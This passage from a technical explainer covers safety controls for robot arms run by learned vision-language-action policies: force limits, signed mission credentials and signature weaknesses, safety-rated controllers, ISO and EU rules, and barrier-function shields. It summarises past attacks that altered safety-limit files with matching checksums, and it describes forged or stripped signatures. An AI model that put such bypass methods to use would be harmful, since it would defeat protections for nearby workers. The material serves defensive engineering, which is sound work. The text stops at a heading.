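A force of 103 N may be within the limits for a hand. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a study of padded robots, cites the specification's limits for the back of the hand as 280 N during the first half second of contact and 140 N after that. Results differ for other parts of the body. The table applies the same formula to the same arm at 0.5 m/s, using Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's values for the body.

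| Body part | Force at 0.5 m/s | Limit for sustained contact | Speed that produces 45 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 103 N | 140 N | 0.22 m/s |
| Lower arm | 130 N | 160 N | 0.17 m/s |
| Chest | 235 N | 140 N | 0.10 m/s |
| Face | 244 N | 65 N | 0.09 m/s |

According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification allows contacts shorter than half a second to reach at least twice the force allowed in sustained contact, so a brief impact on the chest could still be acceptable. For the head, DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, says the workplace layout should generally rule out contact.

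The surroundings matter too. The calculation for the hand assumes that it can move away. If it is resting on a table, it can't, and the robot's full effective mass takes the place of the reduced mass:

F = 0.5 × √(11.4 × 75,000) ≈ 462 N

At the same permitted speed, the force on a hand resting on a table is more than four times as high as on a hand in open space, and well above the 280 N limit for the hand. According to DGUV, clamping of hands and lower arms determines the design of most such workplaces. A credential with a single speed limit permits the same speed whether or not the hand can be clamped.

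The model also treats tissue as a perfect spring and leaves out the force from the motors. Real impact forces can be higher or lower than it predicts. DGUV therefore calls for measurements where there is no previous experience to rely on, made with a fixed instrument that contains a spring and records at least 1,000 values per second.

DGUV also bars testers from relying on a speed or force limit during these measurements unless the limit is a safety function. They must switch off any other limit or assume the worst case. If only a credential check holds the packing arm to 0.5 m/s and the arm can reach 2.0 m/s, testers have to assume 2.0 m/s. At that speed, the model gives about 414 N for a hand that is free to move.

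### Broad grants and stolen keys

A verifier enforces whatever limits someone has signed. A manager who is tired of signing new credentials might sign one that allows 2.0 m/s in every zone for a year. The verifier would then refuse almost nothing, even though it was working correctly.

A missing condition has the same effect, as Chepuri and Srivastava found in their tests. They wanted the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission policy didn't include that condition. When the planner proposed a return to base, the gate correctly followed the policy and accepted it. After they added the condition, the gate again followed the policy correctly and rejected the same action.

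The main proposed remedy is to grant the robot only the permissions that one task needs. A permission can also depend on progress, allowing an action before the robot collects a package but not afterwards. Showing the operator the structured mission before signing helps to expose mistakes if the operator reads it. This review is especially important because a language model may have drafted the fields.

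Riskier actions can require more approvals. AuthGuard-R computes a risk score from factors such as the action, place and force, and uses it to require one, two or a larger fixed number of approvals. Each approval applies to one version of the mission, so approving entry to one restricted room doesn't allow the robot into others. Approvals add delay, since people usually take far longer to respond than software takes to check a signature.

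Multiple approvals also limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief with the manager's key can approve anything the manager could, but can't use it alone to authorize an action that requires three separate keys. Ordinary actions that need only one signature remain exposed until the site withdraws the key and every verifier has received notice of the withdrawal.

A key kept in a security chip is harder to copy, but an attacker who takes over the manager's computer may still be able to get signatures from the chip. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude stolen keys and malicious operators from their proofs because a signature scheme can't detect whether the key's rightful user has good intentions.

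An attacker without a key can sometimes reuse an old credential. AuthGuard-R binds each mission to one robot and keeps a registry of missions that are complete or no longer valid. If a technician restores that registry from yesterday's backup, a mission that finished this morning may look unused. The system needs storage that no one can roll back undetected, or a trusted copy of the registry elsewhere.

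### Weaknesses in the signature scheme

All of these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, in which the two AI companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the standards that NIST, the US standards institute, has set for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

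The statement doesn't reveal whether the weaknesses affect Ed25519, the signature algorithm in the HDP-P sample code and the AuthGuard-R prototype. If they do, an attacker might be able to forge a credential in either system without stealing a key, and a site that relies on that algorithm alone would have no second signature to check.

Ratify signs each credential with a hybrid of two algorithms, Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65, the second of which comes from NIST's post-quantum standards. An attacker would have to break both to forge a credential, and they rest on different mathematics. Ratify Protocol's *Hybrid post-quantum crypto* gives the sizes and approximate times on a modern PC processor.

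| | Ed25519 alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Signature size | 64 bytes | 3,373 bytes |
| Time to verify one signature | 150 microseconds | 400 microseconds |
| What a forger must break | Ed25519 | Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65 |

With the longer signatures and keys, a complete proof with one delegation is about 11 or 12 kilobytes. That is small compared with a camera image, but it could matter on a slow radio link, and the smaller processors in many robots will need more time to process it.

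ML-DSA, which relies on problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), has also come under new scrutiny. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, puts the attack far beyond practical reach. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA, and Ratify uses a larger one. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises current users of ML-DSA to change nothing for now, because a hurried replacement could introduce mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses described in their joint statement are unrelated to this work.

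Replacing Ed25519 outright with a newer algorithm would carry its own risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but a robot maker that had adopted HAWK alone would have had to replace it. CIRG encourages hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, and systems that let engineers replace an algorithm quickly.

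A hybrid signature protects a robot only if the verifier requires both signatures, as Ratify Protocol's Rust code does. In an early draft of its guidance, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, warns that the parts of a hybrid signature may be separable, so an attacker could remove one and present the other alone, which is called a stripping attack. If a site added ML-DSA to HDP-P but kept old verifiers that accept Ed25519 alone, an attacker could target those verifiers. The finished guidance, IETF's *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, notes that not every system needs a hybrid.

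A second signature does not correct errors in the record. Both of Ratify's signatures cover the same bytes, so if the record omits the number for a force limit, neither signature covers that number. A thief who copies both secret keys can also produce a valid hybrid signature.

If someone breaks Ed25519 in ten years, they could forge a credential dated 2026. A robot whose verifier checks expiry would reject it, but the forgery could still mislead investigators about who approved a movement before an accident. Ratify's documentation gives such backdated forgeries as a reason to add the post-quantum signature now.

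Robots often stay in service for many years, which makes the choice of signature algorithm harder to reverse. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the US National Security Agency warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the agency also wants operators to be able to swap algorithms. The advice is for national security systems, but a factory that buys an arm with a fixed algorithm faces the same difficulty. The arm's update process needs equally strong signatures, because an attacker who can forge an update could install a verifier that accepts every request.

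## What limits do safety-rated robot controllers already enforce?

The limits in the arm's safety-rated controller apply whether a command comes from the learned policy, a maintenance program or an attacker. Forging a credential doesn't give someone control over those limits.

Universal Robots makes robot arms that often work next to people. It publishes a list of the arms' safety functions, which are parts of the control system whose failure could increase the risk to people.

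### The limits on a Universal Robots arm

Engineers can set the limits below for each installation. The tolerances, taken from Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, are the margins between the arm's normal operation and each limit.

| Limit | What it restricts | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Angle of each joint | None listed |
| Joint speed | Turning speed of each joint | 1.15° per second |
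| Safety planes and tool orientation | Where the tool and elbow may go, and how the tool may tilt | 40 mm and 3° |
| Speed | Speed of the tool and elbow | 50 mm/s |
| Force | Force at the tool and elbow | 25 N |
| Momentum | Momentum of the whole arm | 3 kg m/s |
| Power | Mechanical work per second | 10 W |
| Stopping time | Time the arm needs to stop | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | Distance the arm travels while stopping | 40 mm |

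Safety planes are flat boundaries in space, and engineers could use several to enclose zone A at the packing station. The controller can check the elbow, the tool flange (the plate that holds the gripper) and up to two more points on the tool against these planes.

The speed limit applies to both the tool and the elbow. According to Universal Robots, no part of the arm between these two points can move faster than they do, so the limit covers that section too. Joints need their own speed limits because in some arm positions, called singularities, moving the tool slowly requires a joint to move very fast.

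The safety function enforces the force limit by limiting each joint's torque. A joint's torque equals the force at the tool multiplied by the distance between the joint's axis and the line along which the force acts. If that distance is 0.8 m, a force of 45 N corresponds to a torque of 36 N·m. If the arm folds up and the distance shrinks to 0.1 m, the same torque would produce a force of 360 N. The safety function therefore keeps recalculating each joint's torque limit.

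The three wrist joints are so close to the tool that they need an extra torque limit, which is on by default. If someone disables it, the wrist may exceed the force limit, according to Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*.

The force limit is meant for clamping, when the arm presses a person against something. For a brief impact, the momentum limit is more useful. Momentum is mass times speed, so under this limit the arm must carry a heavy box more slowly than a light one. An HDP-P or Ratify credential has a single speed limit, which is the same for both boxes.

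The power limit restricts the sum of each joint's torque τ multiplied by its turning speed ω:

P = τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + … + τ₆ω₆

Here the safety function reduces the motor current and torque but maintains the speed.

The two stopping limits apply even before anyone asks the arm to stop. If engineers set the stopping time limit to 300 milliseconds, the arm may move only at speeds from which it can stop within that time. The ordinary control software continuously calculates the stopping time and slows the arm when necessary. The safety function repeats the calculation and cuts the power if the result exceeds the limit, according to Universal Robots' German-language manual, *e-Serie Benutzerhandbuch*.

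The arm also slows down as it approaches a safety plane, so that it can stop before crossing it. This fails if another device switches a plane on when the arm is already too close. The arm then stops within its stopping limits, but past the plane.

After the force limit stops the arm, the arm backs off to where it was before it exceeded the limit. The ordinary controller makes this movement, and Universal Robots states that it isn't part of the safety function. An engineer assessing the risk of a trapped hand therefore can't count on the arm to release it.

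### How the controller detects a breach and stops the arm

The safety system has two independent channels that monitor each other. In a typical two-channel design, each channel receives its own measurement of a joint's position, calculates the speed and compares it with the limit. Either channel can stop the arm. If the two measurements disagree, the system treats the difference as a fault and stops the arm, even if neither channel has detected a speed above the limit.

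The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop:

- **Stop Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately.
- **Stop Category 1** slows the arm to a standstill and then removes the power.
- **Stop Category 2** brings the arm to a standstill but leaves the power on.

The functions table lists a Category 0 or 1 stop for a breached limit or a detected fault. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists only Category 0, so an engineer should check the arm's manual. The emergency stop button triggers a Category 1 stop. A light curtain, which detects when someone breaks a beam of light, normally triggers a Category 2 stop, making it easier to resume work.

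The type of stop also affects the gripper. An emergency stop cuts the power from the arm to the tool, so a gripper that needs this power to keep its hold could drop the box. A Category 2 stop from a light curtain leaves the tool's power on.

### What Performance Level d means

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions from Performance Level a, the lowest, to e. Each level covers a range of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). A failure is dangerous if it could prevent the safety function from working, for example from stopping an arm that moves too fast. Level d covers probabilities from one in ten million to one in a million per hour.

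Universal Robots gives its functions Level d and a PFH below 1.8E-07, which means 0.00000018 per hour. At exactly that rate, one dangerous failure would occur on average every 5.6 million hours, or about 630 years of continuous operation. For 1,000 arms that each run 4,000 hours a year, the expected number for one safety function would be

1,000 × 4,000 × 0.00000018 = 0.72 per year

Most of these failures would not hurt anyone, because the arm would also have to exceed the limit near a person before someone found the fault.

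The arms also have a Category 3 design (unrelated to the stop categories), which means a single fault can't disable the safety function. Two faults together still could, which is why the channels have to monitor each other. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has certified both the performance level and the category, according to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*.

A safety function that includes another device is always less reliable than the robot's part alone, so engineers have to add the device's PFH to the robot's. If a laser scanner with a PFH of 2.0E-07 triggers the stop, the total is up to 3.8E-07, plus the PFH of any safety relay in between.

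A PFH is calculated, so it isn't directly comparable with a success rate from an experiment. It also doesn't cover mistakes in the settings, such as a speed limit set to 5.0 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s.

### Why a limit of 250 mm/s gives a slower robot

An arm that worked right at its safety limit would stop constantly, because small variations in speed would take it over the limit. Universal Robots' *Safety Tolerances* describes how the ordinary controller avoids these stops by using its own, stricter operational limits. These aren't safety-rated, but they keep the arm from reaching the safety-rated limits.

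The margin is large at low speeds. On the older CB3 arms, it is 150 mm/s. In *Setting safety speed*, a thread on the company's forum, a user complains that a limit of 250 mm/s lets the arm work at only 100 mm/s. Working at 250 mm/s would require a limit of 400 mm/s, and the safety system would then no longer guarantee that the arm stays within 250 mm/s.

On the newer e-Series, the tolerance is 50 mm/s. If the controller subtracts it in the same way, the results are as follows.

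| Safety limit | Working speed, CB3 | Working speed, e-Series |
|---|---|---|
| 250 mm/s | 100 mm/s | 200 mm/s |
| 400 mm/s | 250 mm/s | 350 mm/s |
| 500 mm/s | 350 mm/s | 450 mm/s |

At the packing station, a safety limit of 0.5 m/s would therefore hold an e-Series arm to about 0.45 m/s, slightly below the speed that the manager's credential permits. The effect on force is larger, because a tolerance of 25 N would leave only about 20 N of a 45 N limit for the work itself, provided that the arm accepts such a low setting.

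Another participant in the forum thread replies that no standard requires a general limit of 250 mm/s and that the risk assessment should determine the value. But Universal Robots does initially limit the tool to 250 mm/s in manual mode, where someone moves the arm to teach it positions.

### What ISO 10218-1:2025 changed

ISO 10218-1 sets out what a manufacturer must build into an industrial robot, and ISO 10218-2 covers the finished installation. In February 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 edition of Part 1. According to Universal Robots, the old edition named four safety functions, while the new one defines 15 and gives criteria for testing them. The contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists speed monitoring and limits on stopping time and distance among these functions.

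The new edition also divides robots into two classes. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025), a commentary from the robot manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric, gives the thresholds.

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Up to 10 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Maximum force | Up to 50 N | Over 50 N |
| Maximum speed | Up to 250 mm/s | Over 250 mm/s |

The class depends on the robot's design, not on how a site uses it. The packing arm has 20 kg of moving parts, so a credential for 45 N and 250 mm/s wouldn't make it a Class I robot. Taczała expects simpler safety measures to be enough for Class I, but only where the whole application is low-risk. A light, slow arm can still injure someone if it holds a blade.

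Taczała gives requirements for the safety functions, such as Performance Level d with Category 3, or a PFH below 4.43E-07. Universal Robots publishes a PFH bound less than half that value.

ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work next to a robot depends on the application as well as the machine. For example, an arm that is safe to work next to when it packs soft toys may be unsafe when it packs knives.

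This edition adds cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer has to assess whether an attack could create a safety risk and, if so, protect the hardware, software and configuration data against unauthorised access. Taczała lists measures such as closing network ports, changing default passwords and requiring authentication to change the safety configuration.

Universal Robots' current arms are certified to the 2011 edition. The company plans to certify new products to the 2025 edition by January 2027. Existing arms can receive the new software, but it won't make them compliant with the 2025 edition.

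### What the safety controller does not measure

The safety system does not cover the end effector, which is the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm. Universal Robots states that its system neither protects the end effector nor monitors whether it works. The 45 N limit restricts how hard the arm pushes, but a gripper with its own motor could squeeze a finger with 200 N while the arm stands still. A long box in the gripper may also stick out beyond a safety plane while every point the controller checks is still inside.

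The controller also can't check whether the arm is packing the right box or who gave the order. The 2025 edition introduces a requirement, called single point of control, that only one source at a time may command motion. On a Universal Robots arm, that source is either the teach pendant (the handheld control panel) or an external computer with explicit permission. This prevents conflicting commands, but if an attacker has taken over the permitted computer, the arm will still carry out the attacker's commands.

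Without additional sensors, the controller can't detect people until the arm touches them. A laser scanner connected to one of the safety inputs can stop the arm or switch it to a second set of limits, which Universal Robots calls Reduced. The packing station could allow 0.5 m/s normally and 0.2 m/s when someone is close. The change takes up to half a second, so the engineer has to account for that delay when deciding how far the scanner must reach.

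### How passwords and checksums protect the settings

A robot's safety limits are stored as data, like the numbers in a credential. To change a limit on an arm that runs PolyScope X, the current Universal Robots software, an engineer unlocks the safety settings with a password, enters the new value and applies it. The controller then has to restart, according to Universal Robots' *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings*. Switching to the Reduced limits is much quicker because the controller already stores both sets.

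Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* describes separate passwords for administration, operating mode and safety. An operator can therefore start a program without being able to change the speed limit. The robot also logs changes that affect security. However, the company's published instructions, *Safety Configuration*, include the default safety password, so that password offers no protection until someone changes it. A shared password also doesn't identify the person who used it, whereas a signature at least identifies the key used to sign.

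Passwords protect only the interfaces that require them. Universal Robots acknowledges that some of its communication interfaces can't authenticate or encrypt messages. It tells customers to block incoming connections from neighbouring networks and to close unused ports.

A checksum is a short value that software calculates from the settings. It normally changes when any setting does, so an engineer can write it down after approving the settings and compare it later to notice a change. Universal Robots' *Software Handbook PolyScope X* (2026) lists a safety checksum among the items in the screen's sidebar.

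A site can also automate this comparison. A participant in the ABB forum thread *Safety Checksum To PLC* names functions that read the checksums of SafeMove, the robot manufacturer's safety system. A robot program can send these values to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that often coordinates a production cell. If a value differs from the approved one, the PLC could prevent the cell from starting.

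An ordinary checksum is good at revealing accidental changes but weaker against deliberate ones because, unlike a digital signature, it involves no secret key. Anyone who knows the method can calculate the correct checksum for altered settings. If the checksum is short or simple, an attacker may even be able to adjust the altered file until its checksum matches the original's.

### What security researchers were able to change

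Two 2017 studies show what an attacker could do with access to these data. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, took control of an ABB controller through flaws in its software. They then changed parameters of its control loop, so that the arm followed its unchanged program inaccurately. They also showed that an attacker could give the operator false information about the robot's state, such as whether its motors were on.

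*Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017), by Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive, describes an attack that changed the safety limits themselves on Universal Robots arms of that period. Apa used a flaw in a network service to take over the controller's computer, then replaced the file that contained the limits. Apa also made the new file's checksum match the old one, because engineers often write the approved value on the robot. After a restart, the arm would use the new limits, and someone who compared the checksums would not detect the change.

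The CB3 arms of that time reached the end of their product life in 2022, and both attacks relied on particular software flaws, so the attacks don't establish that current arms are vulnerable. They do show that a PFH can't measure the risk of an attack. A PFH covers random component failures, whereas an attacker can give both safety channels the same false limit. Their results would then match, and the arm would keep running.

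### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes protecting these settings a legal requirement for new machinery. A Northern Ireland Assembly note on a 2026 amendment confirms that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some older publications give 14 January, the date in the original text before a correction listed by IBF Solutions.

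Under the heading "Protection against corruption", the regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for safety and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine also has to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not, so an altered speed limit should leave a trace. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique, so manufacturers may use passwords, checksums, signatures or a combination, as long as the protection is adequate.

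A separate section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions through a risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. That includes changes the machine makes while learning. For the packing station, the company that combined the arm with its gripper and surroundings usually counts as the manufacturer, since Universal Robots supplies the arm as partly completed machinery.

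Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Safety planes can enforce the movement space, but none of the safety functions in the table above can keep a machine to its task. It is also unclear which machines this wording covers, since a VLA model whose parameters stay fixed after installation may not count as self-evolving. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, industry associations have complained that the same phrase is unclear elsewhere in the regulation.

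The associations also asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when related rules in the Cyber Resilience Act take effect. They argued that the technical standards would arrive too late and estimated compliance costs at more than one million euros per platform. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that the dangers of remote access were already well known and that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so with more time.

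The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the starting date unchanged but changed how the law treats AI in machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These will apply to AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people and stops the arm.

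## How does a runtime shield keep a learned policy inside a limit?

A safety-rated controller without extra sensors reacts to a person only on contact. A runtime shield that receives the position of a person's hand can correct the policy's commands before contact, slowing the arm or steering it around the hand while the work continues.

### Why clipping can't prevent a collision

The simplest shield clips the command, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face, has a component that does this. According to the *LeRobot documentation*, it keeps the tool's target inside a box-shaped workspace and checks for large jumps. In an example from Mintlify's *robot processors*, a guide to the library, the workspace ends at x = 0.5 m and the policy outputs x = 0.7 m. The software sends 0.5 m and leaves the other two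 coordinates unchanged.

The same component can limit speed by scaling down any step that is too long. The default maximum step of 5 cm would allow 1.25 m/s at 25 actions per second, so an engineer at the packing station would have to lower it to 2 cm.

The component's only settings are the box and the step length. If someone reaches into the middle of zone A, a command to move towards their hand at 0.4 m/s is inside the box and below the speed limit, so the software passes it on unchanged. In the pipeline that Hugging Face describes for hand-held controllers, the software clips the command before it calculates the joint angles, so clipping restricts the tool but not the elbow.

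A better rule would account for the distance to the obstacle. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for Thea, software that lets a language model control mobile robots. Before the robot's base moves, Thea takes a new reading of the free space around it and shortens the movement to fit. If no direction is clear, Thea blocks the movement. The paper leaves force limits and safety around people as open problems.

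This rule suits a base that moves in a straight line. An arm has several links that swing in curves, and it should slow down well before it runs out of space.

### The barrier condition

Control barrier functions give a general rule for slowing down. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h of the robot's state x. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For the packing arm, h could be the distance from the gripper to the nearest obstacle or to the edge of zone A.

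The shield then requires every command to satisfy

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large, the arm may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at h = 0 the arm may not go any further. If a disturbance pushes the arm across the boundary, h becomes negative and the condition makes the arm move back.

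In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in a safe set if h never decreases at the boundary. Some later methods applied that rule everywhere, which would stop the packing arm from ever moving closer to an obstacle. The term αh removes this restriction. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero in place of αh, but shields often use the simple product. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on controller design, also uses the product.

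To apply the condition, engineers need a model of how commands move the robot:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the command, f describes how the state changes without one, and g describes the command's effect. The shield looks for the command closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇h measures how h changes with the state, so the constraint is the barrier condition written in terms of u. A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and computers can solve small ones very quickly. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the solution is that command. Engineers can add a constraint for each additional obstacle or boundary.

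Ames and colleagues prove that a robot starting in the safe set stays there if its controller always satisfies the condition. The proof requires that the controller's output vary smoothly enough with the state, that h have a nonzero gradient at the boundary, and that every state have a command that satisfies the condition.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose the gripper moves along a straight line towards a fixed obstacle. Let h be the clearance between them and u the gripper's speed towards the obstacle. The clearance shrinks at speed u, so ḣ = −u and the barrier condition becomes

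u ≤ αh

With α = 10 per second and a clearance of 4 cm, the highest permitted speed is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.5 m/s, the shield sends 0.4 m/s, the nearest permitted value. At a clearance of 5 cm or more, the shield would leave the command unchanged.

If the shield could adjust the speed continuously, the clearance would shrink exponentially and never reach zero. Real software holds each command for a short time. With steps of 50 ms, the clearance after one step is

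h_next = h − 10h × 0.05 = 0.5h

so it halves each time. The table assumes that the policy keeps asking for 0.5 m/s and that the arm reaches each new speed at once.

| Time | Clearance | Speed the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 40 mm | 0.40 m/s |
| 50 ms | 20 mm | 0.20 m/s |
| 100 ms | 10 mm | 0.10 m/s |
| 150 ms | 5 mm | 0.05 m/s |

A command that satisfies the condition when the shield calculates it can still lead to a collision if the step is too long. If the shield held each command for 150 ms, the gripper would travel 60 mm at 0.4 m/s and hit the obstacle. A smaller α makes the arm slow down earlier, which leaves more margin for such errors but slows ordinary work.

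### When the obstacle moves

Now suppose the obstacle is a hand that approaches the gripper at 5 cm/s. The shield measures its position at every step but treats it as stationary, so it still permits u = 10h. The hand takes away another 2.5 mm in each step:

h_next = 0.5h − 2.5 mm

The clearance starts at 40 mm and falls to 17.5, 6.25, 0.6 and −2.2 mm over the first four steps. It settles at −5 mm, so the shapes the shield uses for the gripper and the hand overlap by 5 mm. At that point the condition makes the gripper retreat at 5 cm/s, as fast as the hand advances, so the overlap stays the same. In general the clearance settles at −v/α, where v is the speed of the obstacle. For a hand moving at 50 cm/s, the overlap would be 5 cm.

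*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the barrier condition for moving obstacles, which contains an extra term for the change in h that the obstacle causes. In this example the term is −0.05 m/s, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 10h − 0.05

At 4 cm, the shield now permits only 0.35 m/s. The gripper and the hand approach each other at 0.4 m/s, so the clearance again halves at each step and stays positive.

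To use this term, the shield needs an estimate of the hand's speed, and the arm needs room to retreat. *Differentiable Optimization Based Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) points out that no command can protect a fixed-base robot from an object that hits its base. The same is true when the obstacle is much more agile than the robot.

### AEGIS turns a camera image into a barrier

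A barrier function needs distances, but a VLA model works from images and words. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, connected the two in AEGIS, a shield that works with existing VLA models without retraining them. It prepares the barrier in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the camera image and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
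2. An object detector finds the named obstacle in the image.
3. Depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the farthest 20% as possible errors and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that encloses the remaining points.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program with α = 10 corrects each command.

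To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the arm rarely hits anything. They added everyday objects to 16 tasks as obstacles, either close to the target or directly in the arm's path. They ran each of the 32 resulting scenarios 50 times with different object positions, for 1,600 episodes. The table compares π0.5, a widely used VLA model, with and without AEGIS.

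| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision, gripper moves but doesn't rotate | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Episodes without a collision, full movement | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, gripper moves but doesn't rotate | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Tasks completed, full movement | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Avoiding collisions often helped with the task too, because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can end up in front of the target. But on the longest tasks, with full movement, AEGIS lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the shield can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as higher above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

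The averages also hide large differences between scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that in one group of eight scenarios, AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the scenario. The paper's own method, which applies constraints while the policy generates its actions, averaged 84% on that group against about 75% for AEGIS, but its episodes took about 50% more steps.

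Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions mainly on perception. The vision-language model may identify the wrong object, the detector may locate it badly, or the software may discard points that belong to the obstacle and fit an ellipsoid that is too small. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock something over. Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, but they present those trials in a video, without collision rates.

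Later shields find the obstacle in other ways. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), for example, uses the policy's own attention weights, which indicate the parts of an image that affect its output.

### Guarding the whole forearm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, September 2026) extends AEGIS to more of the arm and to moving obstacles. The extended shield covers the gripper and wrist with one ellipsoid each and the long forearm with three overlapping ones. Each of the five ellipsoids adds a constraint to the same quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded.

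The shield fits an ellipsoid to the hazard at the start of an episode, as AEGIS does. It then tracks small patches of the camera image from frame to frame (optical flow) and shifts the ellipsoid with them every five control steps. It doesn't change the ellipsoid's size or orientation, so it relies on the hazard sliding without turning much.

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the shield on π0.5 in simulation, with 624 episodes for each of six conditions. The hazard stood still in one condition and moved at 50 mm/s in the other five, either around a small circle, back and forth over 300 mm, or away by 50, 150 or 300 mm. An episode counted as a collision if anything other than the planned motion displaced the hazard by more than 1 mm. It counted as a safe success if the robot completed the task without a collision.

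| Movement of the hazard | Collisions, π0.5 alone | Collisions, AEGIS | Collisions, multi-link shield | Safe success, π0.5 alone | Safe success, multi-link shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.49% | 22.76% | 21.15% | 14.74% | 52.40% |
| Circle, 25 mm radius | 78.85% | 38.14% | 33.65% | 18.59% | 48.72% |
| Back and forth, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 36.54% | 37.18% | 51.92% |
| Away, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 25.32% | 23.88% | 44.07% |
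| Away, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 24.52% | 39.58% | 49.04% |
| Away, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 22.44% | 42.15% | 56.41% |
| Average | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% | 29.35% | 50.43% |

The 1 mm threshold includes very light disturbances, some without contact between the robot and the hazard. If only recorded contacts count, the average falls from 53.85% to 13.17%, so the shield removes an even larger share of the more serious events.

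Agarwal and Raghunathan also ran AEGIS on the original SafeLIBERO scenes, using the published code with a different vision-language model. The robot collided in 30.75% of episodes, close to the 31.1% implied by Hu and colleagues' results. Guarding the wrist and forearm helped there too. With the same perception and a fixed hazard estimate, the collision rate fell from 31.31% with only the gripper guarded to 25.19% with all five ellipsoids.

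Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested the shield on a small physical SO-101 arm, which performed four tabletop tasks while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the shield and 13 times without. The sample is small, and a hand-carried hazard doesn't follow the same path twice, but the result agrees with the simulations.

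### What the guarantee assumes

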